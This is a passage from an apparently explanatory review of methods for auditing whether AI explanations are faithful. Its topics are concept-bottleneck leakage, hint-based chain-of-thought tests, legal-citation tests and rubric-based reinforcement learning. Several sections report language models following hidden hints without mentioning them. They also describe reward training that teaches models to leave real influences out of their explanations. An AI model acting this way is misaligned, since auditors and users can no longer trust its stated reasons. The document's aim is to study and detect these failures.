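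The drop in accuracy under the penalty shows how much a model had relied on leaked information. In one task, a model had to identify an object's shape from criteria that were weak predictors of shape. An ordinary bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time and the version with the strongest penalty only 24.9%, although both still predicted every criterion correctly. On bird photographs, where the criteria were much more informative, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%. On a collection of everyday images, however, even the strictest version kept nearly as much leaked information as the ordinary model.

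*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a smaller improvement without that sacrifice. Its method, which uses its own leakage penalty, reduced leakage about the task by 30% and roughly halved the error in the criteria.

### Whether some leakage is benign

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Lists of criteria are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed criteria will be inaccurate, and few people will want to use it. The paper considers leakage benign if the additional information makes up for what the criteria omit and if the information about each criterion stays in the part of the model that a correction changes.

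The evidence comes from a bird-identification task with only 22 criteria for 200 species. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A second model had 500 additional unnamed values, a side channel that Espinosa Zarlenga counts as leakage. It identified 73.3% of the birds and predicted the criteria almost as well as the first model. Its training had rewarded it for giving the right answer once all the criteria were correct. The two models weighted the criteria similarly. For an average species, they shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, about as many as two separately trained copies of the model without leakage (4.5).

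Verghese and colleagues replied in October 2026 with a proof that these conditions do not make corrections safe. A model can come arbitrarily close to meeting them and still perform arbitrarily badly after a correction. The correction changes the criterion but leaves the additional information unchanged, so the verdict network may receive a combination it was never trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga had partly anticipated this, noting that the effect of a correction also depends on how the verdict network uses its inputs.

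Leakage remains a problem for an audit whichever side is right. The unnamed values accounted for roughly 26 percentage points of accuracy on the birds, even though few of them were among the most heavily weighted inputs. In a skin classifier, a gain of that size could come from a valid sign that the checklist omits or from surgeons' ink, and the model would meet the two conditions equally well either way.

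### Stated reasons that omit what mattered

Researchers can test a language model's written explanation, which has no criterion scores to correct, by adding something to the question that should not affect the answer. They record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

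*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this kind of test in 2023. They suggested an answer in the question or arranged the worked examples so that the right answers followed a pattern. Both methods influenced the models, but their explanations mentioned neither change.

In 2025, Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Young extended the test to 12 open models and 498 questions. The table's figures for Anthropic's study come from Young's account.

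| Study | Model | How often the explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | Lowest of 12, Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Young | Highest of 12, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |

A keyword search of Young's data found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. An auditor who sees only the answer and its short justification would miss most of these acknowledgements.

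The percentages also depend on the method used to decide whether an explanation acknowledged a hint. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, agreement between two methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06. Small differences between models in such studies are therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

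In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Some prompts ended with a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. ChatGPT-5's accuracy fell from 92% to 27%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of the cases but followed it about as often as the other two, which almost never mentioned it.

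These hints were blunt, and a model may reasonably treat a line that gives the correct answer as information from the user. But a doctor reading the explanation would still need to know that the answer came from that line and not from the patient's symptoms. Weaker influences do not always change a model's answers. When the right answer in the worked examples was always option B, the models showed almost no preference for B afterwards.

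Afolabi and colleagues also tested the reasons the models did state. Each reasoning step had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. The team blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again, and only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. The other steps may still have mattered. If a rash and a blood test each point to the same disease, a model that uses both may give the same answer after losing either one.

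*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to how these tests define faithfulness, arguing that reasoning can be faithful even if it does not mention the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find good clinical evidence for it. An explanation that gave only the evidence would be incomplete rather than false. In an audit, though, an omission can be as serious as a false statement. A lender that leaves out a principal reason for refusing credit has not met its duty, even if every reason on the notice is true.

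### Naming a legal rule without depending on it

Legal explanations usually cite an authority, such as a treaty article or an earlier case. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether changing the authority changes the verdict. They asked seven open models different legal questions about the same facts. In one comparison, a model decided whether the facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and then whether they violated Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment.

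When prompted to name the authority they relied on, the models named the right one in 67% to 100% of their answers. When the team changed the authority, the verdict changed less consistently, in 30% to 77% of cases on the human-rights and US Supreme Court tasks and 43% to 50% on a contract task.

These rates do not measure faithfulness directly. The same facts may violate neither article, in which case an unchanged verdict is correct. Some verdicts also changed because of ordinary instability. In the comparison of Articles 8 and 3, rewording the question changed 14% to 23% of verdicts, depending on the model, while switching the article changed 31% to 59%. Switching the article therefore had an effect beyond that of rewording, but a smaller one than the raw figures suggest.

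Another task asked the models to choose the correct statement of what a court had decided. When the team replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe", the models changed their answers at most 22% of the time. Here, too, keeping the same answer may have been right, because the surrounding passage was unchanged and could have been enough to identify the correct statement.

People can also reach a verdict first and write the reasons afterward, as Beebe suspected judges did with their findings on minor trademark factors. An auditor cannot tell from the order of the text whether the reasons determined the verdict. In the experiments by Sadhu and colleagues, models named the authority near the start, always before settling on a verdict, yet many verdicts stayed the same when the authority changed.

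### When the rubric becomes the training target

Developers can use a rubric to train a model as well as to grade it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same question, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

Under the earlier chest-pain rubric, a reply that recommends an ambulance but allows driving scores 12.5%. One that also asks about symptoms scores 50%, and one that recommends an ambulance and asks about symptoms without mentioning driving scores 100%. The average of the three scores is about 54%. Group relative policy optimisation, a common method, compares each reply's score with the group average, so it strongly reinforces the third reply and discourages the first.

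Training a model on rubric scores is useful because many professional questions have no single answer that a computer can check. The model should get better at whatever the items cover, such as calling an ambulance. It would learn nothing about drug doses from this rubric, which has no item on them, and Farrow and colleagues found similar gaps in published medical rubrics. The grader's biases would also become part of the reward. If the grader favours long answers, as most of the AI judges in Rwanda did, training will reward them too.

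Rewarding written reasoning creates a further problem because the grader sees only the text. Suppose a rubric gives two points for citing the veil and one for citing irregular dots, and deducts one for citing anything irrelevant. A model that relies on surgeons' ink can get all three points by citing the veil and the dots, but it loses a point if it also truthfully cites the ink. Training on these scores would teach the model to omit the ink from its explanation, but would not penalize it for using the ink to decide.

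Anthropic's 2025 study found a similar gap between what models did and how they explained it. According to Young, when reinforcement learning made models rely more on hints to earn reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Rewarding correct answers made their explanations somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

The examples a model learns from can cause the same problem. *JPO* (2026) describes a system that learned to predict criminal judgments partly from a teacher model's explanations. The teacher had access to each judgment, and in early experiments it reasoned backwards from the outcome. The developers then required it to reason forward from the facts. The trained system predicted sentences better, and its predicted outcome changed more often when lawyers edited a decisive fact.

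A model can also score better on an audit measure while making worse decisions, as did the breast-ultrasound models that Lai and colleagues trained to reduce harm from corrections. The hint experiments and the ultrasound study show that a model can improve on a measure without deciding better. But neither used a professional rubric as the reward, so they don't show how often rubric training has this effect. A direct test would record rubric scores and missed diagnoses before and after the training. One reason to measure both is that MedGemma had near-perfect BI-RADS reasoning scores but missed about two-thirds of the cancers on ultrasound.

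### Changing one criterion

To find out whether a model uses a criterion, an auditor can change only the facts relevant to that criterion and check whether the verdict changes as the rule requires. For *JPO*, lawyers edited one fact in each of 500 criminal cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. Each edit should have changed the outcome.

The choice of starting case matters because a decision may have several sufficient reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes an applicant for US public housing who has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. If an auditor lowers only the assets, a model that applies the rules correctly will still refuse, so the unchanged verdict does not show that it ignored the assets.

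Overlapping reasons like these are common in benefit rules. Arunkumar V wrote a computer program that applies the eligibility rules for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, and ran it on every combination of ten simplified facts. Of the 3,108 combinations that led to a refusal, 2,176 (70%) had at least two sufficient reasons. The share among real applicants may differ, since some combinations are much more common than others. An auditor can avoid the problem by starting with cases that fail on only one condition, as in a dedicated test set, or by changing at least one fact in every sufficient reason.

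An explanation can fail in the same way. If a model tells the housing applicant only about the assets, she may reduce them, reapply and be refused again because of the home. Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on refusals of this kind, most of which had several sufficient reasons. Of the explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the applicant refused even if she had changed everything they cited. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct identified these explanations no better than chance. A strong AI judge could identify them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

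Even with a well-chosen case, this test cannot reveal whether something else also influences the decision. A classifier that uses both the veil and the ink will respond correctly when the auditor removes the veil.

### Holding the criteria fixed

An auditor can find such a model by keeping the features covered by the criteria the same and varying everything else. With a skin classifier, the auditor can add ink marks, change the lighting or use photographs from another clinic. With a language model, the auditor can reword the case, change irrelevant details or add a hint. If the verdict changes, something other than the listed criteria has influenced it.

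The auditor has to hold the true criteria fixed, not the model's scores for them. In a strict bottleneck, identical scores produce identical verdicts, so a test that fixed the scores would never find a problem. In the leakage example, both moles had a veil, but ink raised the veil score from 0.71 to 0.79 and changed the verdict. Only a comparison that matches moles on what dermatologists see would expose this.

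A model's verdict can change for a valid reason even when the checklist results stay the same. Two moles with the same results may differ in the size of the veil, and a good model might take that into account. The model could also be using a valid sign that the list omits, so the auditor still has to find out what caused the change. An unchanged verdict is also limited evidence, because the auditor can only vary influences that someone has thought of. A classifier whose verdicts are unaffected by ink and lighting could still respond to hair.

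Shanklin and colleagues break tests of faithfulness into three choices: which altered cases to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. As with refusal notices, the auditor should make these choices before seeing results. In a hint test, for instance, a model appears much more faithful if the auditor counts acknowledgements of the hint anywhere in the reasoning than if the auditor counts only those in the final answer.

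### Keeping some criteria out of training

If a developer trains a model on the checklist, an auditor can ask the developer to leave some items out of training. Suppose the checklist has 40 items and the developer rewards the model on only 30. If the model's score rises from 50% to 80% on those 30 but only from 50% to 53% on the other ten, the model has mostly learned to satisfy the items it was rewarded for. If both scores rise by similar amounts, it has probably learned something more general.

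The same idea works for a bottleneck model. The developer can train it without the label for irregular streaks, and the auditor can then check whether its veil score predicts streaks better than the true presence of a veil does. If it does, the veil score contains information about the missing criterion, as the two scores did in the three-fact experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues.

Reserved criteria, those held back from training, can give false reassurance if they resemble the ones used in training. A model trained to include questions about breathlessness may also include one about sweating, and score higher on a reserved criterion without making better decisions. Criteria written by the same experts may also share an omission, such as doses. The auditor should choose reserved criteria that cover different skills from the training criteria, and compare the scores with an outcome determined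 independently of the rubric, such as a biopsy result.

Reserved criteria also lose their value with use. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and uses the reserved items to choose which one to release, the auditor needs new items for the next test.
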